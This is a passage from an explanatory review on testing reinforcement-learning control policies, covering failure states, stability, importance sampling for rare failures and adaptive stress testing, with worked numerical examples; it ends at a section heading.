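# Learned control policies: finding the states where they fail and verifying that learning is stable

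## What is a learned controller, and what counts as its breaking down?

A controller is a device or program that steers a system by repeatedly measuring its condition and choosing what to do next. Examples include thermostats, autopilots, and the software that keeps a walking robot upright. Traditionally, an engineer writes the rule that links measurements to actions, usually from equations that describe the system. A learned controller gets its rule from training instead, and the rule is usually a neural network, a function with many adjustable numbers called parameters. The most important training method here is reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical score for what follows, and adjusts the rule to make high scores more likely.

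### How trial and error produces a policy

*Control invariant set enhanced safe reinforcement learning* (Bo, Agyeman and colleagues, 2023) trained controllers for a simulated chemical reactor, a stirred tank in which a heat-producing reaction runs. The *state* is the set of numbers that describes the system at one moment, here the concentration of the reactant and the temperature of the mixture. The *action* is whatever the controller sets, here the temperature of the coolant, between 285 and 315 kelvin. The *policy* is the rule that maps what the controller observes to an action. After each action the simulator computes the next state and a *reward*, a number that rates the step, here 10,000 if the tank stayed within a set of safe states and minus 1,000 if it left. An *episode* is one run from a starting state to a stopping point, here 200 steps. Each policy trained for 10,000 episodes,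 or two million steps, and the algorithm updated the network after every ten episodes.

The quantity that training tries to raise is the expected discounted sum of rewards,

J = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …],

where the expectation runs over starting states and chance events, and the discount factor γ, a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less. At the reactor's γ of 0.99, a reward 100 steps ahead counts for 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, of an immediate one. No one supplies the correct action at any step. In the common actor-critic arrangement, which Vernade, Eberhard and colleagues (2026), in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control*, explain for readers from both fields, one network (the actor) picks actions while another (the critic) estimates the long-run reward that follows from them, and each update shifts the actor towards actions with high estimates.

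The system and its policy form a *closed loop*, in which each action affects the next state and that state determines the next action. A controller's mistake therefore moves the system into a slightly unusual state, where the next action may be worse. An image classifier doesn't have this problem, because a mistake on one picture doesn't change the next picture.

Most of this training happens in simulators, where a tank can run away a thousand times without doing damage. Vernade and colleagues trace a cultural difference between reinforcement learning and control engineering to this. Reinforcement learning researchers are used to millions of simulated trials, often with no safety constraint, and judge a method by its benchmark scores, while control engineers are used to real plants and expect a proof. *Reinforcement learning for control* (Buşoniu, de Bruin and colleagues, 2018) had described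 the same split eight years earlier, with reinforcement learning researchers pursuing a freely chosen reward and control engineers pursuing stability. People from the two fields can therefore disagree about whether the same controller works.

### Unfamiliar states and failure states

An *unfamiliar state*, also called out-of-distribution (OOD), is unlike those the policy encountered in training. A *failure state* is one from which the policy leads, or is likely to lead, to a defined failure such as a fall or a collision.

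A state unlike the training data is not necessarily one where the policy fails, though people understandably confuse the two because networks do tend to get worse away from their training data. *A Simple Unified Framework for Anomaly Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2021) defines abnormal states as those beyond the scope of the policy, which could be read as a definition of failure. In its tests, the abnormal states are game screens with added noise, screens altered by an attacker and screens from other games. The tests label each screen by how it was produced, regardless of what the policy does next.

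In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argued for separating the question of whether an input is unfamiliar from whether the network gets it wrong. They studied image classifiers, but the point also applies to controllers. In one of their examples, a network correctly labels 94% of test images, and 80% when the images are noticeably brightened. A monitor that rejected every brightened image as unfamiliar would discard about four right answers for each wrong one. It would also accept ordinary images that the network gets wrong.

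A state can be familiar or unfamiliar to a learned controller, and the controller's policy can succeed or fail from it. Experiments have found all four combinations. Success from a familiar state is the normal case. Lan, Zhang and Hsieh (2023) found both unfamiliar cases in *Can Agents Run Relay Race with Strangers?*. They started each policy from states in the middle of successful runs by other, independently trained controllers. These states were recoverable, because the other controller had gone on to succeed from them. They were also unfamiliar, because different controllers move in different ways, and the states they visited hardly overlapped when plotted. On a simulated humanoid, policies that failed in 3.9% of regular tests failed from 81.6% of the states taken from other policies trained by the same algorithm. On a four-legged robot, policies failed from only about 2 to 10% of such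 states, depending on the algorithms paired. The states were just as unfamiliar, but a four-legged body tolerates more error, so the policies mostly coped.

The remaining combination gets the least attention: the policy fails from a familiar state. In the reactor study, Bo and colleagues started every training and test episode from the set of states that some choice of coolant can keep safe, and the policies did not learn during testing. They tested 20 trained policies for 10,000 episodes each. The policies let the tank escape in 0.02% to 13.90% of episodes, with a mean of 8.42%. Five times as much training brought the mean down to 4.84%. Many of the bad starts may lie near the edge of the set, where there are few samples and little margin for error. But they are still within the training range, so a detector of unfamiliar states would be unlikely to flag them.

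Many algorithms learn only from runs of the current policy. For these algorithms, according to *How to Enable Uncertainty Estimation in Proximal Policy Optimization* (2022), a state met early in training and then abandoned no longer counts as familiar, because later updates overwrite what the network had learned there. The OOD label also applies to more than states. According to *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), it can refer to a change in the starting states, the sensors, the dynamics or the reward, and you can't tell from the label alone which of them changed.

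### An example with one number

A system small enough to solve by hand makes these distinctions exact. Let the state be a single number x with target 0, changing at the rate

x′ = x + u,

where x′ is the rate of change over time and u is the action, which can never exceed 1 in size. With no control the state runs away from 0, and faster the further out it gets, rather like a broomstick tipping off a palm. Suppose that training covered states up to 0.5 in size and produced the policy u = −2x, clipped at 0.6. That is, the policy applies −2x where this is no larger than 0.6, and otherwise pushes back with 0.6. Failure means not returning to 0. The system is symmetric, so positive x is enough.

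- For x up to 0.3 the clip plays no part. Then x′ = x − 2x = −x, and the state decays to 0.
- For x between 0.3 and 0.6 the action is −0.6, so x′ = x − 0.6. This is negative, and the state falls until it reaches 0.3, after which it decays as before. The fall takes ln 3 ≈ 1.1 units of time from 0.5, and ln 30 ≈ 3.4 from 0.59.
- At exactly 0.6 drift and push cancel, and the state stays where it is.
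- Above 0.6, x′ = x − 0.6 is positive, and the state runs away.

The *region of attraction*, the set of states from which the closed loop returns to its target, is therefore every state smaller than 0.6 in size. A controller that used the full permitted force would recover from more states. Under u = −1 the rate is x − 1, which is negative for every positive x below 1, so the policy −2x clipped at 1 recovers from all states smaller than 1 in size. No controller can recover from a state above 1, because even the strongest push, u = −1, leaves x′ positive. At x = 1, full force can hold the state still but cannot bring it back.

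| Size of x | Familiar? | This policy | Best possible controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| up to 0.5 | yes | recovers | recovers |
| above 0.5, below 0.6 | no | recovers | recovers |
| 0.6 or more, below 1 | no | fails (the policy's fault) | recovers |
| 1 or more | no | fails | cannot recover |

Training did not reveal the fault. A push of 0.6 is enough for every state up to 0.5, so the policy brought the state back from every start in training. From 0.7, the state takes ln 4 ≈ 1.4 units of time to reach 1, and until then a better controller could still take over and bring it back.

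The table has no familiar failure states. There would be some if training had covered starts spread evenly up to 0.7 and still produced this policy. The policy would then fail from one in seven familiar starts.

The boundary at 1 has a general counterpart in the edge of the viability kernel, which Heim and Spröwitz (2018), in *Beyond Basins of Attraction*, define as the set of states from which some sequence of actions can avoid failure forever. A system that starts outside the kernel fails within a finite time under any policy, though not necessarily at once. *Learning from Outside the Viability Kernel* (2018) describes a simple model of a hopping robot. Below a height of 0.675 on the model's scale, every action available to the robot leads to a lower hop, until it hits the ground. Failures from such states should not count against a policy, because no policy could have avoided them. This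 is why Lan and colleagues tested only from states that another controller had survived.

### Three things called stability

Pullum (2022), in *Review of Metrics to Measure the Stability, Robustness and Resilience*, reviewed 248 papers on reinforcement learning and found little agreement on what "stability" means. Her own definition (a small change in the training set yields a similar model) differs from the three meanings that matter most for controllers.

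*Closed-loop stability* is a property of a finished policy and the system it steers. If the system starts near its target, it stays near it, and in the stronger, asymptotic sense it also returns to it. Engineers usually prove this with a Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity that decreases along every path. *Stability of learning* is a property of the training run, and means that the parameters and the policy's performance settle without diverging or collapsing. A third kind of stability concerns a controller that keeps learning while it operates, so that the system, the policy and the learning rule all affect one another. In *A framework for online, stabilizing reinforcement learning*, Yaremenko, Malaniya and Osinenko (2022) consider the extreme case of a controller that starts work with no prior training, and call closed-loop stability a major challenge there.

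A training run can converge on an unstable loop. Take x′ = x + u again, ignore the limit on u for a moment, and consider policies u = −kx. The closed loop is x′ = (1 − k)x, which returns to 0 only if k is above 1. Let the cost (the negative of the reward) be x² + u², discounted by e^(−3t). From a start x₀ the state is x₀e^((1−k)t), and the total cost comes to

x₀²(1 + k²) / (1 + 2k).

This is smallest where k² + k − 1 = 0, at k ≈ 0.62. The cost there is 0.62x₀², against x₀² for the stable choice k = 2. A training run that worked perfectly would therefore settle on a policy under which the state grows without limit. The discount is deliberately steep, weighting a cost one unit of time ahead at 5%. With a discount rate below 2 the best k does exceed 1, and Vernade and colleagues show that for linear systems with quadratic, undiscounted costs the optimal policy also stabilises the loop. Maximising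 reward can therefore produce a stable policy, but whether it does depends on the reward chosen. *KCRL* (2022) describes the usual practice as leaving stability implicit, in the expectation that unstable policies will incur high costs, which gives a trained policy no formal guarantee.

Conversely, a stable closed loop does not imply that training settled. A training run might swing between k = 0.5 and k = 2 forever, but an engineer who saves a copy at k = 2 still has a stable closed loop.

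Learning while controlling a real system adds another problem, because the early policies act on that system. A run that moves from k = 0 to k = 2 and stops there has converged, and in a simulator its early policies do no harm. On a real system, a state of 0.5 reaches 1 under k = 0 after ln 2 ≈ 0.7 units of time, and if the limit on u applies, no later policy can bring it back. Buşoniu and colleagues also distinguish offline from online learning. Convergence results partly address the offline case, where the algorithm is not in the loop, but they leave open how to make every intermediate policy a stabilising one online. *MAD* (2025) adds that an unstable intermediate policy can also disrupt the learning.

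Even a learner that picks only stabilising policies can make a system unstable by switching between them. Suppose the state is a pair of numbers (a, b) that the controller can reset at each step. One policy turns (a, b) into (2b, 0), another turns it into (0, 2a), and either policy on its own reaches (0, 0) in two steps. Alternating them takes the state from (0, 1) to (2, 0), (0, 4), (8, 0) and so on, doubling its size at each step.

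A controller that keeps learning in service can be stable even if its parameters never settle, and even if a frozen copy of it would fail. Adaptive control, the older engineering tradition of controllers that retune themselves, aims to keep all signals bounded and drive the tracking error to zero. Vernade and colleagues note that in the standard scheme the parameters "do not necessarily converge". The controller may learn only enough for the task. A frozen copy can fail if, for example, k starts at 0.5 and grows at the rate k′ = x², with x starting at 0.1. Then (k − 1)² + x² stays constant at 0.26, so x rises to about 0.51 and returns to 0 while k settles near 1.51. The learning controller stabilises the system, but a copy frozen at k = 0.5 would not.

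### Why average reward does not settle the matter

Average reward combines starting states, moments in time and chance events into one number. In the one-number example, the policies clipped at 0.6 and at 1 both return to the target in every test from starts up to 0.5, though their regions of attraction end at 0.6 and 1. A flat reward curve does not prove that learning has settled, because if the reward only counts returns to the target, the clip could drift from 0.6 to 0.51 during training without changing the score. The costs of 0.62 and 1 above rank a policy with an unstable closed loop ahead of one with a stable closed loop. More data would not change that ranking, and theorems about how much data a learner needs usually concern the discounted reward. *Reinforcement Learning for Control with Probabilistic Stability Guarantee* (2026) notes that these theorems do not address closed-loop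 stability. Rare failures, such as those of a simulated humanoid that fails once in 110,000 episodes, barely affect the average.

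## Why can ordinary testing miss the states on which a policy fails?

Ordinary testing starts a policy from states drawn at random, as they would occur in operation, and counts the failures. This works well for a policy that fails once in 50 episodes, but if a policy fails once in 100,000, a tester can run as many episodes as the policy had in training and still see no failure.

### How many random episodes are enough?

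Let p be the probability that an episode ends in failure. If episodes are independent, the first failure occurs after 1/p episodes on average, but the number varies widely. The chance of no failures in n episodes is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−pn) for small p. That chance is still about 37% after 1/p episodes and 14% after 2/p.

Suppose now that a tester has run n episodes and seen no failure. The 95% bound on p is the value at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

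(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, which gives p ≈ 3/n. So 3,000 episodes without a failure support at most the claim that the policy fails less than once in 1,000 episodes.

If the tester does see failures, the exact binomial (Clopper–Pearson) bound on the failure rate is about 4.7/n after one failure and 6.3/n after two. *CORE-RL* (2026) uses this bound as an acceptance test, and passes a policy only if the bound is below the highest failure rate the user will tolerate. Its example of a tolerable rate is 5%, which takes 45 episodes without a failure at 90% confidence. A tolerable rate of one in 100,000 would take about 230,000.

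Measuring p takes more episodes than bounding it. An estimate from n random test episodes has a relative standard error of about 1/√(np), so getting it to 10% takes around 100 failures, or 100/p episodes. The problem gets worse as policies improve, because the same number of episodes turns up fewer failures. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (He, Tian and colleagues, 2026) calls this the curse of rarity.

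*Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a car company for which one at-fault accident outweighs 100 million miles of faultless driving. The company needs a failure rate below 10⁻⁸ per mile. To show this with 95% confidence, it would have to drive 300 million miles without an at-fault accident (by the 3/n rule), and start again whenever it changed the policy. Even then, the result would hold only for the mix of roads and weather in the test.

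### Learning from earlier versions of the policy

Uesato and colleagues, then at DeepMind, showed that the problem already affects ordinary research policies. They tested agents (trained policies) on two simulated tasks. In the driving task, the agent steers a car round a track whose shape is set by twelve numbers, and fails if the car hits a wall. In the humanoid task, the agent must keep a body with 21 degrees of freedom standing, and fails if the head drops below 0.7 metres. The starting poses came from another trained agent's successful runs, so it was possible to stay upright from each of them.

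After fewer than 300,000 episodes of training, the median humanoid agent failed once every 110,000 episodes. A tester who ran 30,000 episodes would have a 76% chance of seeing no failures. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one, the tester would need to run about 330,000 episodes, more than the agent was trained on.

The natural remedy is to predict which starts are risky and test those. Let f(x) be the probability that the agent fails from start x. A network can learn to approximate f, but it needs examples of failure, and 300,000 episodes of the finished humanoid agent would supply about three. Uesato and colleagues took their examples from earlier in training, when the agent failed more often. Each training episode had already provided a starting state, an outcome, the stage of training, and the amount of random exploration in the agent's actions. They discarded the earliest episodes,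 in which the agent failed very frequently, and kept the last 200,000 for the humanoid and the last 150,000 for driving.

They explain why this can work with an idealised case. Suppose that the failure probability splits into two factors,

f(x, θ) = g(x) h(θ),

where g says how hard the start is and h how fallible the agent is at stage θ. If an earlier version fails 100 times as often as the final one, it supplies 100 times as many failures from which to learn g. The network will estimate h badly for the final agent, since that agent hardly ever fails. But an error in h multiplies every predicted risk by the same number, so the riskiest start remains the riskiest.

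The approach depends on earlier versions of the agent failing in ways related to the final agent's failures. If an agent learned a new gait late in training and that gait made it fall in a new way, the predictor would have few or no examples of such falls. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that their approach is insufficient when the final agent's failures look nothing like the earlier ones. Their only support for the assumption is that it worked well in their two tasks.

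The search itself is simple. It draws 1,000 random starts for driving, or 10,000 for the humanoid, picks the one with the highest predicted risk, and runs the agent from there. If the agent copes, it draws a new batch. The prediction costs almost nothing compared with a simulated episode. The medians over five agents were:

| | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes per failure, random testing | 1,000 | 110,000 |
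| Episodes per failure, guided search | 5 | 33 |
| Reduction in episodes | 198-fold | 3,100-fold |
| Time per failure, random testing | 2.7 hours | 77 hours |
| Time per failure, guided search | 1.1 minutes | 6 minutes |

The reduction is the median of five ratios, so it differs slightly from the ratio of the medians. Training the predictor took another 5 minutes for driving and 70 for the humanoid, which lowers the overall speedup to 27-fold for driving and 61-fold for the humanoid.

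An alternative that takes less computation is to rerun the agent from the starts on which it failed during training. On the humanoid, this took a median of 10,000 episodes to find a failure, far fewer than random testing needed. But one of the five agents had learned to handle every such start while still failing from others, so the reruns found none of its failures.

Random testing also makes it hard to choose between policies. Uesato and colleagues looked for the most reliable of 50 versions of the humanoid agent, taken from different points in training. After random testing, 36 of the 50 had never failed, so there was no way to rank them. If 500,000 episodes are split evenly, each version gets 10,000, and one that fails once in 110,000 episodes has a 91% chance of showing no failures. Guided testing quickly eliminated the weak versions and picked one that was more than three times as reliable.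 Simply choosing the last version would not have been safe, because the failure rate went up and down during training, whereas average reward usually improves fairly steadily.

These results come from simulated agents of 2018, but *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports the same gap between random and guided testing in a commercial product. Two guided methods, including adaptive stress testing, found failures in an autonomous trucking system, while random testing found none.

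Like the chemical reactor's failures, the humanoid's began from familiar states, because the search drew its candidate poses from the same distribution as training did. A detector of unfamiliar states might therefore raise no alarm until the robot was already falling. The driving case is less clear, because the test tracks were generally easier than the training tracks but may still have been unfamiliar. To make the driver more reliable, Uesato and colleagues trained it on tracks with sharper turns than those in the test, and fewer than 20 of the training tracks had shapes that the test could produce.

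### How importance sampling turns guided tests into a failure rate

A guided search picks starts that are likely to lead to failure, so its failure rate is a poor estimate of the failure rate in operation. The humanoid agent failed in about one of every 33 guided episodes and one of every 110,000 random ones. *Importance sampling* corrects for the choice of starts by weighting each failure. The share of starts of kind x in operation is s(x).

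1. Choose another distribution of starts, q(x), that favours risky ones. This is called the *proposal*.
2. Run n episodes from starts drawn from q. Record cᵢ = 1 if episode i fails and 0 if it does not.
3. Give each episode the weight w(xᵢ) = s(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ). A start that the proposal picks ten times as often as operation would has a weight of one tenth.
4. Estimate the failure probability as p̂ = (1/n) Σ w(xᵢ)cᵢ.

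On average, this gives the right answer, because q cancels:

Σ q(x) · [s(x)/q(x)] · f(x) = Σ s(x)f(x) = p.

The estimate is unbiased, meaning it is right on average, as long as q gives some probability to every start from which the policy can fail.

The choice of q determines how widely the estimates scatter. Their variance depends on q only through the sum Σ s(x)²f(x)/q(x). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, and because the q(x) add up to 1, this sum is never smaller than (Σ s(x)√f(x))², and it reaches that minimum when

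q(x) ∝ s(x)√f(x).

The best proposal weights each start by the square root of its failure probability, so a start that fails four times as often gets only twice the weight. The square root appears because the outcome of an episode is partly random even when the start is fixed. If each start either always failed or never failed, its failure probability would be 1 or 0, the square root would make no difference, and the best proposal would run only failing starts.

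Suppose a walking robot has two kinds of starting state. Ordinary starts make up 99% of operation and lead to a fall once in a million episodes, while awkward starts make up 1% and lead to a fall once in 25. The true failure probability is 0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.01 × 0.04 ≈ 0.000401. The best proposal samples each kind in proportion to s√f, where s is its share of operation and f is its failure probability. This is 0.99 × 0.001 = 0.00099 for ordinary starts and 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.002 for awkward ones, so about 33% of the sampled episodes should have ordinary starts and 67% awkward ones.

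| Kind of start | Share in operation | Failure probability | Share under the proposal | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99% | 0.000001 | 33% | 2.99 |
| Awkward | 1% | 0.04 | 67% | 0.015 |

In 1,000 guided episodes, about 669 begin from awkward starts, and about 27 of those end in a fall. Each fall counts for 0.015, so the estimated fall rate is 27 × 0.015/1,000 ≈ 0.0004. A run of 1,000 random episodes has a 67% chance of producing no falls. Random testing would need about 46 times as many episodes for its estimate to vary as little.

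In practice f is unknown, so Uesato and colleagues use the learned predictor in its place. They draw a random start x, keep it with probability √f(x), and otherwise draw again. On the humanoid, estimating the failure rate to within a factor of three with 95% confidence took 15,000 guided episodes, compared with 510,000 random ones. On the driving task it took 750 guided episodes, compared with 11,000 random ones. These 34-fold and 14-fold savings are much smaller than the 3,100-fold and 198-fold savings for finding a single failure, because an estimate has to reflect every kind of failure in the right proportion.

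### What happens when the proposal neglects a class of failures

An unbiased estimate can still be wrong nearly every time. Suppose half of the robot's awkward starts lean left and half lean right, and each kind leads to a fall once in 25 episodes. If the robot fell only to the left under earlier versions of the policy, a predictor trained on those versions would rate right-leaning starts as safe. Suppose the resulting proposal then picks a right-leaning start only once in 10,000 episodes.

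In a test of 1,000 episodes, the chance of seeing a fall to the right is then about 1,000 × 0.0001 × 0.04, or 0.4%. In the other 99.6% of tests, the estimate will be around 0.0002, half the true failure probability. When a fall to the right occurs, its weight is 0.005/0.0001 = 50, so it adds 50/1,000 = 0.05 to the estimate, which is 125 times the true probability. The estimate is still correct on average because these rare overestimates balance the frequent underestimates.

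The data will not look suspicious either. Arief, Huang and colleagues (2020) proved this in *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* for a system with a single random input X that follows the standard bell curve. The system fails if X is above a high value γ or below −kγ, and the proposal is a bell curve centred on γ. If γ = 4 and k = 0.75, failures lie above 4 and below −3. The true failure probability is about 0.00138, nearly all of it from the lower region, which the proposal reaches about once in 10¹² draws. The estimate therefore settles at 0.00003, about 44 times too low, and the scatter measured within the sample does not reveal the error. A thousand draws from the standard bell curve would probably have included a failure.

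This limits what an argument by Uesato and colleagues can show. They take the accuracy of their estimates as evidence that their proposal covers all the failures, since otherwise the variance would explode. The argument holds in their case because they repeated the estimates many times and compared them with up to 20 million random episodes, but someone testing a new policy usually has one estimate and nothing to compare it with.

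The same thing happens with simulated machines. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer, 2024) tests a rule-based controller that balances a pendulum while random torques push it. The pendulum can fall to either side, and does so in about 2 of every 100,000 episodes. The randomness here is in the disturbances during an episode, so the proposal replaces the disturbance model (the assumed probabilities of those pushes) at each step, and an episode's weight is the product of the ratios for its steps.

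Delecki and colleagues used the cross-entropy method as one of their baselines. This standard technique repeatedly refits the proposal to the samples that came closest to failure, and it ended up pushing the pendulum in only one direction. Over ten trials of 50,000 episodes each, its estimates were consistent but wrong, averaging 54% too low with a scatter of only 5 percentage points. Estimates from random testing scattered by 99 points because the expected number of failures was only one per trial. Delecki and colleagues' own method let the proposal depend on the current state, and it learned to push the pendulum further in whichever direction it was already leaning. This covered falls in both directions, and the estimates averaged 4% too low with a scatter of 6 points.

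### What recent estimators do about it

Several methods from 2025 and 2026 try to improve the coverage of the proposal distribution. One option is a heavier-tailed distribution, which places more samples far from the failures already found. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) reports that a light-tailed proposal missed the third of three failure regions and gave a biased estimate, and that a heavy-tailed proposal addresses this.

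A second difficulty is the number of random inputs. *Scalable Importance Sampling in High Dimensions with Low-Rank Mixture Proposals* (Kruse, Schlichting and Kochenderfer, 2025) tests the automatic system that pulls an F-16 fighter out of a dive, using 202 random inputs that describe the starting attitude and the drift of the sensors. The proposal distribution, from which test inputs are drawn, is commonly a mixture of several bell-shaped distributions. Each of these needs 202 × 203/2 = 20,503 numbers to describe how the 202 inputs vary together, but the fitting procedure had about 2,000 samples per round. The low-rank version assumes that the inputs that matter vary along a few directions, eight in these experiments, which reduces the count to under 2,000.

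With the cross-entropy method, the unrestricted mixtures missed more than 99% of the failure probability in all five test problems. The low-rank mixtures came within about 2% of it on average in the four simpler problems, but on the F-16 their estimates were 49% too low, with a scatter of 62 points. The F-16 can fail by hitting the ground or by stalling. The unrestricted mixtures produced only stalls, yet they scored better than the low-rank ones on a standard measure of coverage. That measure compares only the sampled inputs, not how the flights end, so a method can score well on it while missing a whole class of failures.

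Random testing would have done better than the low-rank method on the F-16. The low-rank method used about 69,000 simulated flights. With a failure probability of 0.0006, the same number of random flights would have produced about 42 failures and an unbiased estimate of that probability, with a relative standard error of around 15%.

Another approach is to search in a different space. A *normalizing flow* is an invertible network that can turn a complicated cloud of simulation outcomes into a round one, called the latent space. Kruse, Tzikas and colleagues (2025), in *Enhanced Importance Sampling Through Latent Space Exploration in Normalizing Flows*, fitted their proposals there, reasoning that separate failure regions are easier to reach in a round cloud. Coverage improved on all three problems, but the accuracy of the estimates varied. They were about 4% too low for a racing car, 48% too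 high for a mobile robot, and 61% too low for another version of the F-16 problem, where the same methods without the latent space missed almost everything. Training the F-16 flow took a million simulated flights. At a failure probability of 0.0043, those flights would contain about 4,300 failures, enough to estimate the rate to within about 1.5% by simple counting.

Developers test these methods on fairly common failures because they need random testing to supply the true answer for comparison. The methods are meant for failures too rare to count this way, and good coverage of failures at one in 1,000 is weak evidence of good coverage at one in a million. Neither study by Kruse and colleagues tested a policy trained by reinforcement learning.

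Other methods aim to guarantee a bound on the failure probability even when the proposal is poor. Arief and colleagues train a classifier to enclose the whole set of failures, then estimate the probability of the enclosing set, which is an upper bound on the probability of failure. *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (2021) adds a lower bound from a set that lies inside the failures, which gives an interval. Both guarantees require that if an input causes a failure, increasing any of its components also causes one. That might hold for a car that brakes later and later, but it seems unlikely for a walking robot, which can fall in any direction.

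Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, need no such shape. They draw a fraction α of the starts from a distribution concentrated on suspected failures and the remaining 1 − α from the ordinary one. This is called a defensive mixture. No start is then much rarer in the test than in operation, and no weight can exceed 1/(1 − α). With the weights capped, they can prove a bound for a finite number N of episodes. With confidence 1 − β,

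p ≤ p̂ + √(2V ln(2/β)/N) + 7 ln(2/β) / (3(N − 1)(1 − α)),

where V is the measured variance of the weighted outcomes. When the suspected region is accurate, V is small and the bound tightens roughly in proportion to 1/N, instead of the 1/√N of random testing. They observed close to this rate on a model of adaptive cruise control. On a simulated quadrotor, whose suspected region missed some of the failures, a million episodes gave a bound of 0.0138, against 0.0143 for random testing and a true value of about 0.0137.

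The bound is least useful when the test finds no failures. Its first two terms are then zero, and at 95% confidence with α = 0.15 the last is about 10/N. This is weaker than the 3/N bound from N random episodes without a failure. He and colleagues also mix some uniform sampling into their proposal distribution so that every scenario has a nonzero probability, but they note that a concentrated proposal can still produce large weights.

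A defensive mixture protects against an unsuspected class of failures only through its ordinary random episodes. If a class has probability p and lies entirely outside the suspected region, the test needs about 3/((1 − α)p) episodes for a 95% chance of seeing at least one such failure, where α is the fraction of episodes guided toward that region. With half the episodes guided, a class as rare as the humanoid's falls would take 660,000 episodes, twice as many as random testing alone.

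## How can a search find those states before deployment?

The failure predictor of Uesato and colleagues chose only where an episode started. Many failures also depend on what happens later, such as a gust arriving at the wrong moment or a sensor error lasting two seconds. Other methods therefore search over events during the episode as well. Most treat the policy and its simulator as a *black box*, running them and recording the outcome without using their equations or network weights.

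Corso, Moss and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, distinguish three tasks: finding any failure, finding the most likely failure, and estimating the probability of failure. The first two tasks require a search, while importance sampling helps with the third.

### What a search varies and what guides it

The simplest search varies the starting condition, such as a robot's pose, the layout of a car park or the bends in a track. A search can also vary the disturbances during an episode, such as wind or other drivers' manoeuvres. This reaches more failures, but the number of possible tests grows exponentially with the length of the episode. Ten options at each of 50 steps give 10⁵⁰ sequences.

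A search can also corrupt the sensor readings instead of changing the physical world. Gross, Mazouni and colleagues (2026), in *Gimitest*, give the example of a spacecraft that reads its altitude as higher than it is, so it fires its thrusters late and crashes. Their open-source testing tool can also change fixed properties of the environment, such as gravity or the mass of a cart.

A search needs a signal that separates better tests from worse ones before it has found a failure. The policy's own reward is the easiest to obtain, but it becomes less informative as the policy improves. *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Lin, Meng and Zheng, 2026) gives the example of Cart Pole, a standard task in which a moving cart balances a pole. Every run that lasts 500 steps earns exactly 500, whether the pole hardly moved or nearly fell.

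A search can rank runs that don't fail by how close they came to failure, which for aircraft might be measured by their closest approach. Where the safety requirement is a logical formula, Corso and colleagues describe a more general measure called *robustness*, the margin by which a run satisfies the formula. Suppose that two aircraft must never be within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same time. If they are 450 feet apart horizontally and 130 feet vertically, the horizontal margin is −50 and the vertical margin is 30. They need enough separation in only one direction, so the margin at that moment is the larger number, 30. A run's robustness is its smallest margin at any moment, and a negative value means a failure. The measure can mislead a search when one variable takes much larger values than another.

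A search can favor tests that are likely under a disturbance model, which steers it away from far-fetched failures. It can also favor parts of the test space where it has run few tests, which helps when no other signal leads to the failures.

Earlier work borrowed genetic search and fuzzing from software testing. Genetic search keeps the most promising tests, then mutates and recombines them. STARLA (2023), by Zolfagharian and colleagues, applies this to reinforcement learning. Gross and colleagues describe such methods as using genetic algorithms and machine-learning models to move towards faulty sequences of states and actions. Fuzzing mutates inputs and keeps those that look promising. MDPFuzz applies fuzzing to trained policies and runs every candidate in the simulator.

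### Adaptive stress testing

*Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2020) describes training a second learner to make the system under test fail. This learner chooses the disturbances and earns a high reward for causing a failure through a likely sequence of them. It resembles the opponents that other researchers have trained to beat Go programs, except that unlikely moves reduce its reward. Likelihood matters because a tester can nearly always produce some failure. For example, no policy can prevent a crash if an oncoming car swerves into its lane at the last moment, and a list of such crashes would not help anyone improve the policy.

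Let sₜ be the state of the simulation at step t, let xₜ be the disturbance at that step, and let p(xₜ | sₜ) be its probability density under the disturbance model. The objective is to choose disturbances that maximise the product over all steps,

p(x₀ | s₀) · p(x₁ | s₁) · p(x₂ | s₂) · …,

on condition that the run ends in a failure. Reinforcement learning maximises a sum of rewards, so Lee and colleagues translate the objective into three rewards:

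- log p(xₜ | sₜ) at each step before the end
- a bonus R if the run ends in failure
- −d if it ends without one, where d is the miss distance, such as the closest approach between two aircraft.

The logarithms add up to the logarithm of the product, so among the runs that fail, the most likely one scores highest. The miss distance raises the scores of near misses relative to wide ones, which guides the search before it has found any failure.

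The bonus for a failure, R, must be large enough to outweigh the failing run's lower likelihood. Suppose one run fails with a log-likelihood of −60, and another passes with a log-likelihood of −10 and a miss distance of 20. The failing run scores R − 60 and the passing run scores −10 − 20 = −30, so the failing run scores higher only if R is above 30. With R = 100, the scores are 40 and −30. A second failing run with a log-likelihood of −45 would score 55 and replace the first.

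Many simulators don't reveal their internal state, which a learner would normally need. Lee and colleagues get round this by controlling the *seed*, the number that starts the simulator's random number generator. The same sequence of seeds always reproduces the same run, so the search can return to any earlier point by replaying the seeds that led there. It builds a tree of seed sequences:

1. From the start, follow the seeds with the highest average score so far, plus a bonus for seeds that the search has rarely tried.
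2. Now and then, add a new seed to the tree.
3. From there, finish the run with random seeds, which draw disturbances from the disturbance model.
4. Add up the rewards and update the averages along the path.
5. Keep a record of the best run found so far.

### Results on aircraft collision avoidance

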